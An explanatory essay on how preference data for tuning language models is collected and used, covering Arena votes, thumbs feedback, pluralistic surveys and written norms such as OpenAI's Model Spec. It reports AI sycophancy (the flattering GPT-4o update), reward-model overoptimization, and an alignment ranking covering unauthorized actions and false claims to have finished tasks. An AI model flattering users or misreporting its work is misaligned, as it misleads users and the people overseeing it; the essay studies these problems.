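# Preference data collected without developer guidelines: arena votes, user thumbs and pluralistic surveys

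## What it means to collect preferences without guidelines

Preference data are records of how people judged the answers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it on preference labels, which can be as simple as a choice between two answers or a thumbs-up for one. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this tuning, including how readily it refuses requests and whether it contradicts the user.

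Preference labels often come from people hired to judge answers by a developer's guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as a good answer. Unguided signals are labels from people who have no such instructions and judge by their own standards. Some come from visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, who vote between answers from two anonymous models. Others come from users who press a thumb or a heart while using an assistant. Researchers also collect them through pluralistic surveys, which link each rating to a description of the participant who gave it, so that they can study who disagrees with whom.

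Developers have a practical reason to want preferences collected without guidelines, since nobody has fully written down how an assistant ought to behave. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which described early work at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to show in a choice but hard to turn into rules. The unstated target is this partly articulated idea of good behavior, and the dispute is over whether unguided signals come closer to it than labels from people who follow somebody's written attempt to describe it.

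### From choices to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers a person picked. For example, a user might share a plan for a meal-delivery business that wrongly assumes no subscriber ever cancels, and ask an assistant what it thinks. One answer praises the idea and wishes the user luck. The other points out the missing cancellations and calculates that the money will run out within a year. Someone then picks one of the two. Anthropic's 2022 collection contained roughly 160,000 comparisons between answers.

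No developer can ask a person about every answer that a model produces during training, so a reward model stands in. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit the numbers to the labels, so that answers people preferred come out higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

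Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the flattering answer scores 1.5 and the critical one 0.5, the formula gives about 0.73, so about 73 judges in 100 should pick the flattering answer. Training fits the scores to the judges' choices by minimizing the total loss over all labels. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had given to the judge's choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the judge picked the flattering answer and 1.31 if the judge picked the critical one.

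The same formula can rank whole models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used it to give each model on the site a single score from all its votes. Anthropic's reward-model scores can be converted to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, one point of reward is about 174 Elo points, and a lead of that size again means winning 73% of the time.

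The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a choice between two answers carries no information about whether either was good, and many of the chosen answers can be bad. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 answers that Anthropic's dataset counts as the harmless one of a pair. They judged that 43.7% were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse, and that another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to produce a usable answer. The remaining 11.8% were the kind of answer the dataset was supposed to teach.

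The developer then uses the reward model to score the assistant's new answers, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. If 73 in 100 judges prefer flattery, the flattering answer gets the higher score, and a model trained hard enough toward high scores will flatter nearly every time, rather than 73% of the time, unless the developer penalises it for straying from its starting point.

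The new answers also become less like the ones the judges saw. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their labels in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against the first model and checked it with the second. The two models' scores roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the assistant was learning quirks of the first model rather than anything people had asked for.

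### What guidelines change

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labeling. In prescriptive labeling, annotators apply the standard set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labeling, they give their own view. A company that moderates a social network needs prescriptive labels because it wants a model that enforces its policy; Facebook's moderators worked from guidelines of about 300 pages. A researcher who wants to know how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach inherently better, but they criticize datasets whose makers never chose between them, because these datasets neither survey people's beliefs in a usable way nor encode one belief consistently.

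They also ran a small experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.20 for the group asked about personal feeling, 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 for the group with only the short definition.

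So the definition on its own had no measurable effect. People who were given it still relied on their own views, and the posts they disagreed on did not differ systematically from those the first group disagreed on. If this carries over from hate speech to chat answers, which the experiment did not test, asking labelers to pick "the more helpful answer" is close to giving them no guidelines.

Judges can agree on a label without being right. A rule such as "serious errors come before praise" would produce near-unanimous labels for the critical reply to the business plan, whether or not users want to hear it. Without the rule, the labels split, and the split is hard to interpret because some judges may value encouragement more than accuracy, while others may not have noticed the flaw. Röttger and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of the descriptive approach, since the labels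 alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from belief or error.

People who judge by their own standards, rather than a fixed written one, can also become stricter over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Fourteen pairs came up often in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all of them, on average from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also grew harsher across the wider data, as far as a network address can identify a voter. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Like a "both are bad" vote, a thumbs-down inside a product is an absolute judgment rather than a comparison, so it may well drift in the same way, though Chen and colleagues had no product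 data to check this.

### Who chooses the prompts and the answers

A label is the last of three things that go into a preference dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of probabilities:

$$\Pr(p) \cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p) \cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Someone writes a prompt $p$, one or more models produce the answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a person supplies the label $y$. Guidelines mainly govern the label. Without them, whoever built the website or study still largely controls the prompts and answers. If no prompt invites criticism, for example by asking about a business plan, or if both answers always flatter, the dataset cannot record a preference for candour, however strongly the judges hold it. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways in which paired answers differ,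 from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict what people chose.

Two surveys show how the answers participants are shown affect what they judge. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries. Both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 different models, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values. Movva and colleagues compared the results and found that PRISM's answers differed mostly in style and tone, and in whether the model would engage with a subject like abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers differed in substance, for example with one giving practical steps and another giving advice on mindset.

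Preference collection can be unguided to different degrees, because a study can let raters judge responses by their own standards and still control much of what leads up to the judgment. Arena voters can type whatever they like, but the platform picks the two models, and Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, where the ranking was least certain. Kirk and colleagues say they work in the descriptive paradigm and do not define a good response. They still steered many conversations toward values and controversy, and they told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

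Developers do the least to define what in-product feedback means, so it is hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction. Users tended to give that reaction to encouraging messages, pleasant endings and factual answers they believed were correct. The reward model gave high scores to warm farewells and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

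| Source | Who writes the prompt | What the person has to decide | What goes on record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | The voter, on any subject | Which of two anonymous answers is better, with buttons for "tie" and "both are bad" | The vote, the two models, the time, a scrambled network address | Who the voter is and why they chose as they did |
| In-product feedback | The user, in ordinary use | Whether to react at all | Usually a thumb or reaction to a single answer | What the reaction referred to, and what silent users thought |
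| Pluralistic surveys | A recruited participant, often with a theme to follow | How good each of several answers is, or which is best | Ratings or choices, plus the participant's background | Whether the same person would judge alike outside a paid study |

### What Anthropic told its crowdworkers

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless" reinforcement learning from human feedback), the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, is often used as an example of labels based on people's own intuitions. Bai and colleagues also present it this way, saying that they did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they largely let their crowdworkers decide. The appendix to their paper complicates this description.

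Workers saw basic instructions in a pop-up window when the task loaded. For the helpfulness half, a link led to a longer page with worked examples. In one, a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The assistant couldn't look up fares, so an answer that named an exact one was "a terrible response", which workers should never reward. The page also warned about invented statistics and web addresses, and said the assistant should be polite and decline highly inappropriate requests. About thirty regular workers also had a Slack channel, where Anthropic's staff discussed difficult cases with them and at one point sent more advanced suggestions, such as asking why machine screws belong in a pot of pasta to see whether the model would object.

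The instructions were fairly prescriptive about honesty but not about harm. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two answers, without being given a definition of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some took harm to mean violent crime, while others wrote about farts or what to spell in alphabet soup.

The guidance may have had limited effect. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Workers often preferred answers with dead links, though the longer page had told them to be suspicious of any link. When Anthropic first identified its most prolific workers, roughly twenty people accounted for about 80% of the data. HH-RLHF falls between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches, closer to prescriptive for helpfulness and closer to descriptive for harm.

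### What "the target" could mean

The business plan shows that the unstated target could be at least three different things, and a label that is good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

The target could be whatever pleases the user immediately. For example, a user who has spent weeks on a plan might be glad to hear that it is brilliant. Arena votes and thumbs measure this kind of preference most directly, since people usually give them soon after reading. If this is the target, the flattering answer may be the correct one to train on, and the data that favors it may not be flawed.

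The target could also be what the same user would endorse later. Once the cancellations have come in and the savings are gone, the user may wish for the answer that mentioned these risks, though someone who knew about the flaw and wanted encouragement may still be grateful for the praise. A developer can miss the difference between immediate and later approval even with a written standard. OpenAI starts from its published Model Spec and adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to *Expanding on sycophancy*, one April 2025 update used these ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

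A developer also has to choose one default manner for a great many people, so the target could be a manner that a population could accept. Some users find blunt criticism rude, and others find praise for a bad plan insulting. A Bradley–Terry score pools their preferences. The 73% from the earlier example could come from a hundred people who all lean slightly toward the flattering answer, or from two camps that will never agree, and the formula gives the same gap of 1 either way. Telling these cases apart takes many judges for each answer and records of who they are, which is expensive. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 people rate how toxic texts were, but its budget covered only 15 texts.

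## The case for letting users judge answers to their own questions

The case for unguided signals starts from the fact that only the person who asked a question knows what the answer is for. Someone who asks an assistant to write to their landlord about a broken boiler may want to stay on good terms, or may already have hired a lawyer. If the request doesn't say which, a paid labeler has to guess, and guidelines can at best get all labelers to make the same guess.

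The founders of Chatbot Arena are the best-known advocates of letting users judge answers to their own questions. They launched the site in 2023 as researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and turned it into a company, LMArena (now Arena), in 2025. In slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". LMArena later wrote that its unpaid voters care about the questions they bring and include specialists "you can't hire through labeling firms". According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, co-founder Ion Stoica said that nearly all the experts the founders tried to recruit were too busy, and his colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos argued that people can have a valuable opinion without a doctorate.

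The argument depends on two more premises. The first is that voters judge the answer rather than the company behind it, which the site tries to ensure by hiding the models' names. The second is that when a developer writes the guidelines and hires people to apply them, a high score on their labels shows that the model does what the developer wanted, but not that users wanted the same thing. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, likened voting on the site to taking part in a democracy and told voters that they were guiding AI "towards your values".

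### From a visitor's question to a score

A visitor to Arena types in any question they like. The site sends it to two models and shows both answers side by side, without naming the models. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, and then votes for the first, the second, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote. Visitors can also compare models they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count toward the rankings.

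Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, so it also has to weight the votes. In the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, the fitted scores are the ones that minimize

$$\sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on vote $t$, calculated as for a reward model, and $P(A_t)$ is the probability that the site would show the pair of models in that vote. If one pair is four times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much, so a frequent match-up can't dominate the ranking through volume alone.

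IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported the overall ranking for the week ending November 15, 2026, with a margin of error for each score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. These ranges overlap, so the two models were effectively tied for first. GLM 5.3, in 28th place, scored 1482. On the Elo scale, a 44-point gap means that Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 56% of the votes between it and GLM 5.3, and GLM 5.3 should win about 44%.

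Hiding model names prevents brand bias only if voters can't guess which models they are judging. Chiang and colleagues discard conversations that mention a model or its maker, but a regular visitor may still recognise a model by its style. Anonymity also doesn't remove biases unrelated to brand. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a similar blind ranking inside a chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they mistook the wait for careful thought.

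People can also forge votes, for instance by working out which model wrote an answer and voting for it repeatedly. Chiang and colleagues tried to catch such voters with a statistical test that compares each voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose behaviour was plainly abnormal, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. Arena's *How It Works* now lists a paper on attacks against leaderboards, and ways to reduce them, among the company's research. Scale AI verifies its users and limits each to one account.

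### Can people judge what they don't know?

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the best-known check on Arena's voters, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared the crowd's votes with the judgments of Berkeley graduate students, who served as experts. The researchers drew 160 past comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all of which are now long out of date. They hid the models' names from the experts and asked them to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine. The experts spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

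The crowd agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most battles whoever was judging, so two people voting independently would often have agreed by chance. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how often, based on each judge's share of votes for GPT-4-Turbo and assuming every battle had a winner.

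| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | about 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | about 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | about 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | about 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | about 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | about 76% |

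By this estimate, the crowd did no better than chance at matching the first expert on the Llama battles, and the experts barely beat chance at matching each other on the GPT-3.5 battles. With 160 battles per match-up, differences of a few points could be luck. The study shows that the crowd and the experts preferred the same model overall in both match-ups. It gives much weaker evidence on whether a single vote is reliable, or whether voters can rank two models of similar strength, as they now must at the top of the leaderboard.

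GPT-4-Turbo also won a smaller share of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13B (81%) than of the two experts' votes (89% and 87%). Chiang and colleagues attribute the crowd's extra disagreement with the experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The lower win rate is consistent with voters often missing what was wrong with the weaker answer.

But an expert's judgment isn't always the right standard. The two experts disagreed mostly because some questions had no single correct answer and a reasonable person could have picked either response. The user's private information should matter most in these cases. A graduate student can't tell whether a stranger wanted a friendly letter to the landlord or a threatening one, so if their votes differ, the stranger is probably right.

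Users' private information is about their purposes, and it doesn't help them much in judging facts. The user with the meal-delivery plan knows whether they came for encouragement or criticism. They don't know that their forecast leaves out cancellations, but a labeler with some business experience might notice. Many requests fall between these two cases. Someone who can't write a program can still run one to see whether it works, provided they do so before voting. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects has no such test and has to judge by how convincing each answer sounds.

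### Feedback from people in the middle of a task

Some of Arena's visitors come to try out models, and little depends on which answer they choose. The case for in-product feedback is that people who use an assistant for their own work have more at stake. If the assistant drafts an email, for example, they may have to send it. They also judge the answer in the context of the whole conversation, including corrections and details they gave earlier.

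Scale AI built its ranking, SEAL Showdown, on this idea. Registered users of its chat application talk to whichever model they like, and the application sometimes shows them two answers to their latest message to compare. One comes from the model they were using and the other from a different model, with both names hidden. Users can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then resumes from the winning answer, or from the original model's if neither won, so a careless choice can leave the user with a worse answer to continue from.

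A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a cruder signal than an arena vote. Users know whose product they are rating, so brand bias can affect the rating, and they have no second answer to compare. Someone who has seen only one draft of the boiler letter may give it a thumbs-up without knowing that a much better draft was possible. But thumbs take hardly any effort to give, and a company can collect them without interrupting ordinary use.

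Most real tasks are also easy. Coding made up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning problems 4.0%. Much of the rest was conversation, general questions and requests for writing. Scale AI used language models to grade the prompts for difficulty, and most needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. Anthropic's Claude models came in two versions, one of which spent extra time reasoning before it answered. That version did better on hard prompts, but users submitted too few of them to give it a consistent advantage in the overall ranking.

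Chiang and colleagues had seen something similar on Arena when they took 30 prompts from each of several topics and used GPT-4-Turbo instead of human voters to judge the answers. An earlier version of GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 97% of the prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those about films. Because results can vary this much by topic, users' votes could reveal little about how models handle questions that few users ask, even if every user judged the answers to their own questions perfectly.

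### Who votes and who stays silent

Public voting draws on far more people than most paid labeling. By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, while Chiang and colleagues list 143 people for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Arena users also asked varied questions. When the researchers grouped the prompts by subject, they found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the total. But they expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Adding more voters of the same kind would make the scores more precise but no more representative.

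Scale AI knows more about its voters because they register. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% have a college degree, while 5.1% stopped at high school or earlier. 32.3% are in Asia and 25.0% in North America. About 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer. Scale AI takes this as a sign that they are casual users rather than enthusiasts, but a keen user may also have few comparisons, because the application decides when to offer one and the user can decline. No small group dominates, since people with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total.

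Conversations without votes are harder to study. Angelopoulos reported 82 million votes and 700 million conversations on Arena by mid-2026, or about 12 votes for every 100 conversations. This isn't a true response rate, because some conversations take place in a mode without voting and others contain several votes, but it suggests that a great many conversations end without a vote. LMArena tells visitors that they needn't vote if they are unsure. This probably reduces random voting, but it also means that the votes come from people who felt strongly enough to choose.

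This problem is worse with thumbs, because the answer itself affects who reacts. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 800 of them find it useful. If 1 in 100 satisfied readers and 1 in 10 dissatisfied readers react, the product team gets 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. If those rates are swapped, the team gets 80 up and 2 down. The approval rate is 29% in the first case and 98% in the second, even though the same people read the same answer. A thumbs-up rate therefore means little unless the team also knows how many people reacted and what the others thought.

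The love reactions used to train the reward model for Meta's assistant don't fill this gap, because the makeup of a training set may not match how often users react. A love reaction also records only approval, so its absence could mean that the user disliked the answer or just moved on. A product team could learn more by asking a random sample of users about ordinary answers, including those nobody rated.

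Showdown avoids part of the problem by having users decide whether to take part before they see either answer, so the decision can't depend on how good the answers are. On Arena, visitors see both answers first and can leave without voting. Busy or impatient people may still be missing from Showdown's data.

### What Arena does with its votes in 2026

Arena is now a large business with a ranking for almost every kind of generative model. Its main text ranking covered 394 models and was based on more than 7.9 million votes on August 21, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). Other rankings cover images, video, web development and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). Arena adjusts its scores for style. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard and must normally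 be available to the public.

The same policy lets developers test unreleased models under code names, including several variants of one model. Arena gives them the results and the conversation data to help them improve their models, and it publishes another portion of its data for researchers. It says that it removes personal information first. Arena votes can therefore shape future models as well as rank finished ones. Scale AI is stricter with Showdown. It has promised not to give outsiders the preference data behind its ranking, or any closely similar data less than 60 days old.

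LMArena's commercial ties to developers weaken the claim that its users' votes are independent of them. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations, and it earns its revenue by selling evaluation services to AI labs and other businesses. Developers can learn from its data what voters reward, although they don't tell voters what to prefer.

Arena has also begun to measure some things without relying on voters. Mehr News reports that in 2026 it added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings, which identifies and verifies the checkable claims in an answer. In October it introduced an alignment ranking. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, this ranking covers unauthorized actions, misattributed facts or statements, and false claims to have finished a task. Users often can't see these faults, so someone else has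 to define and look for them. The results can also differ a lot from the votes. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary alignment ranking, while the overall ranking by votes in mid-November had no OpenAI model in its top ten.

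## The case for written norms over user approval

Researchers who want developers to train models toward a written standard believe that a person can know exactly what they wanted from an answer and still be a poor guide to how an assistant should behave. They treat votes and thumbs ratings as evidence about the standard, but object when a developer makes approval itself the goal.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

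### A choice without its reasons

Developers who fit a reward model to people's choices treat preferences as basic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people arrive at preferences through reasons and values, which their choices don't record. A user might vote for the flattering reply to the meal-delivery plan out of kindness or oversight. Either way, the reward model credits the whole reply, including its failure to mention cancellations.

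Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe most preference labels as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A labeler who judges which of two answers is less harmful is applying a criterion, not reporting what they would like as a customer. On this account, the developer wants the criterion, and the labels are examples from which a model can learn an approximation of it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that the labels record judgments made at one time, which the model keeps reflecting after its users and the world have changed.

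This account fits paid labelers better than Arena's voters, who have no criterion to apply. For their votes, the argument must be that even an accurate record of users' preferences can be the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people revise their preferences as they learn, adapt them to what is available, and sometimes face options they can't rank. When someone's preferences conflict over time, more data about them won't show which ones an assistant should serve.

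The argument doesn't apply equally to everything people ask for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that on narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or doing maths homework, people usually know how to trade cost against quality or correctness against length, and a single score can capture those trade-offs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarizing, coding and retrieval, but object to it when people bring an assistant their relationships, difficult decisions and long-term goals. The business plan falls between these cases because the user wants comments on a document but may put their savings into the business it describes.

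### The assistant's role and the people outside the conversation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers replace user approval as the target with the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant wouldn't presume to know what a person wants, or assume that a preference from one situation holds in another. When a person faced a hard choice, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which was best. It would sometimes put the person's values ahead of their immediate request, and would respect other people's interests.

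The standard therefore depends on the task. A user may want a wedding toast to be all praise, but want no praise when having their accounts checked. A general preference for warm answers, learned from millions of votes, would suit the toast but make the check of the accounts worse.

Users' votes also leave out everyone else whom an answer affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Counting those answers might measure enjoyment fairly, but it ignores the writers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. Similarly, when the assistant calls the business plan brilliant, its answer can affect people who don't get to rate it, such as a lender or a friend who leaves a job to join the company.

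Labels can miss harm to outsiders even when labelers are judging harm. If most labelers don't notice a kind of discrimination, a model trained on the majority's labels won't learn to detect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose choosing labelers from the groups most directly affected. That remedy still relies on labels, so it supports choosing labelers carefully as much as it supports writing rules.

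As a different alternative to approval, Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for the user's long-term well-being. The user would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps think them through, or a coach that challenges them. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply "They're probably just busy" may do no harm once, but repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the relationship. Votes on single replies would not capture that harm. Anderson and colleagues would ask users about regret or progress days or weeks later, and eventually train on whole conversations that turned out well or badly. They acknowledge that such data would be expensive and raise privacy problems.

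A developer who trains a model to go against what users approve of can also be accused of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would pick the role, get a short reason whenever the model pushed back, and remain free to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels in the interface could still steer people. Letting users pick the role also limits what the proposal can achieve. The user who most needs to hear about the cancellations may never switch to the coach, so the ordinary assistant would still need its own standard.

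### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's published standard for ChatGPT, the *Model Spec* (2025), contains fixed rules and a larger set of defaults, which users or developers can override. Its February 2025 version addressed sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users who need correction. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's aim that models should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". *Enterprise Sycophancy* (wphillipmoore, 2026) quotes another line from that version, under which the assistant "may politely push back" when a request runs counter to the user's best interests.

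How easily a user can switch off the rule against sycophancy depends on the level OpenAI assigned it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Don't be sycophantic" among that version's user-level rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant can adjust its tone and style to unspoken cues, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default.

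For the business plan, this fairly clearly means that the assistant should mention the cancellations, but tactfully, because the user is obviously excited. If the user writes that they know about the flaw and only want encouragement before a meeting, the assistant can give it. The votes of the 73 judges in 100 who chose the flattering reply don't change either result, though a developer might take them as a sign that users want criticism delivered more warmly.

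Writing the rule down didn't ensure that OpenAI's models followed it. About two months later, in April 2025, the company released an update that it later called overly flattering in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. But the rule gave people grounds for calling the update a failure. If thumbs-up ratings were the only standard, a reply that earned more of them would be better.

A written norm can even encourage flattery. Anthropic trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model uses written principles, called a constitution, to criticize and compare answers. One principle in the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 is to prefer the response that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". On its own, "least negative" favours praise for the meal-delivery plan. Anyone who reads the line can see this problem, and Anthropic could fix it by changing two words.

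### What can be argued with and what can be tested

The strongest practical advantage of a written norm is that the public can examine it. OpenAI says that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

In one example in OpenAI's Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Someone who thinks smokers' interests should count for more can find this decision, quote it and object to it. If the model had learned the same policy from a million votes, critics would first have to show that the policy existed.

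They could still do so with the kind of analysis that Movva and colleagues ran. But such an analysis can't provide a reason for the preference, or a way to correct it other than collecting or weighting the votes differently.

Developers can also check a model against a written norm without asking whether people liked the answer. A tester could give it fifty flawed business plans and count how often it mentions the flaw. Until recently this advantage was mostly theoretical. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and reported that its newer models complied better than its older ones. It admitted that a small part of the improvement came from judging old models by newer policies. OpenAI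 wrote the rules, the tests and the report, so outsiders need to check the result, and they can start with the published scenarios.

### Who writes the rules, and what they miss

Critics of written norms can fairly ask why a few employees of one company should decide how an assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI says that anyone on its staff can propose changes to the Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from many departments approve the final version, but all of them work for OpenAI. Arena's voters have the advantage that the developers didn't hire them, although they may not be typical users.

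The rules also leave many cases open. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and compares it to a national constitution that needs case law to settle disputes its authors didn't foresee. OpenAI adds worked examples and lists of considerations for hard cases, but a labeler or another model still has to interpret them, and personal preferences can return at that point without anyone writing them down.

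Labelers can also follow the text faithfully and miss what the user needed. When OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024, it said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended to use the document as guidelines for labelers. A labeler could check the letter about the broken boiler against every relevant rule, find it clear, honest and polite, and approve it, even though the tenant, who had already hired a lawyer, found the letter useless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this problem by separating how an assistant should help from what each user wants. A norm can require the assistant to ask a question when the purpose is unclear. But an assistant that asked too often would be tiresome, and its users are best placed to say how often is too often. So a good written norm would need some evidence from unguided signals.

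### Asking the public for principles

The main reply to the complaint about employees is to let the public help write the norms. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 American adults. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI. A pilot without this filter had drawn more spam.

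Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't implement, leaving 275 statements.

The next step was to choose among them. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

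$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score multiplies together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees with a statement. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support one statement. About 83% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement they accepted scored 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score only if at least 72% of each group agreed.

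The formula partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one liked. But a minority that the software didn't identify as a group had no such protection, and a principle could pass with 15% of each group against it. The method also leaves out the questions the two groups disagree about most, which are those where a model could most use guidance.

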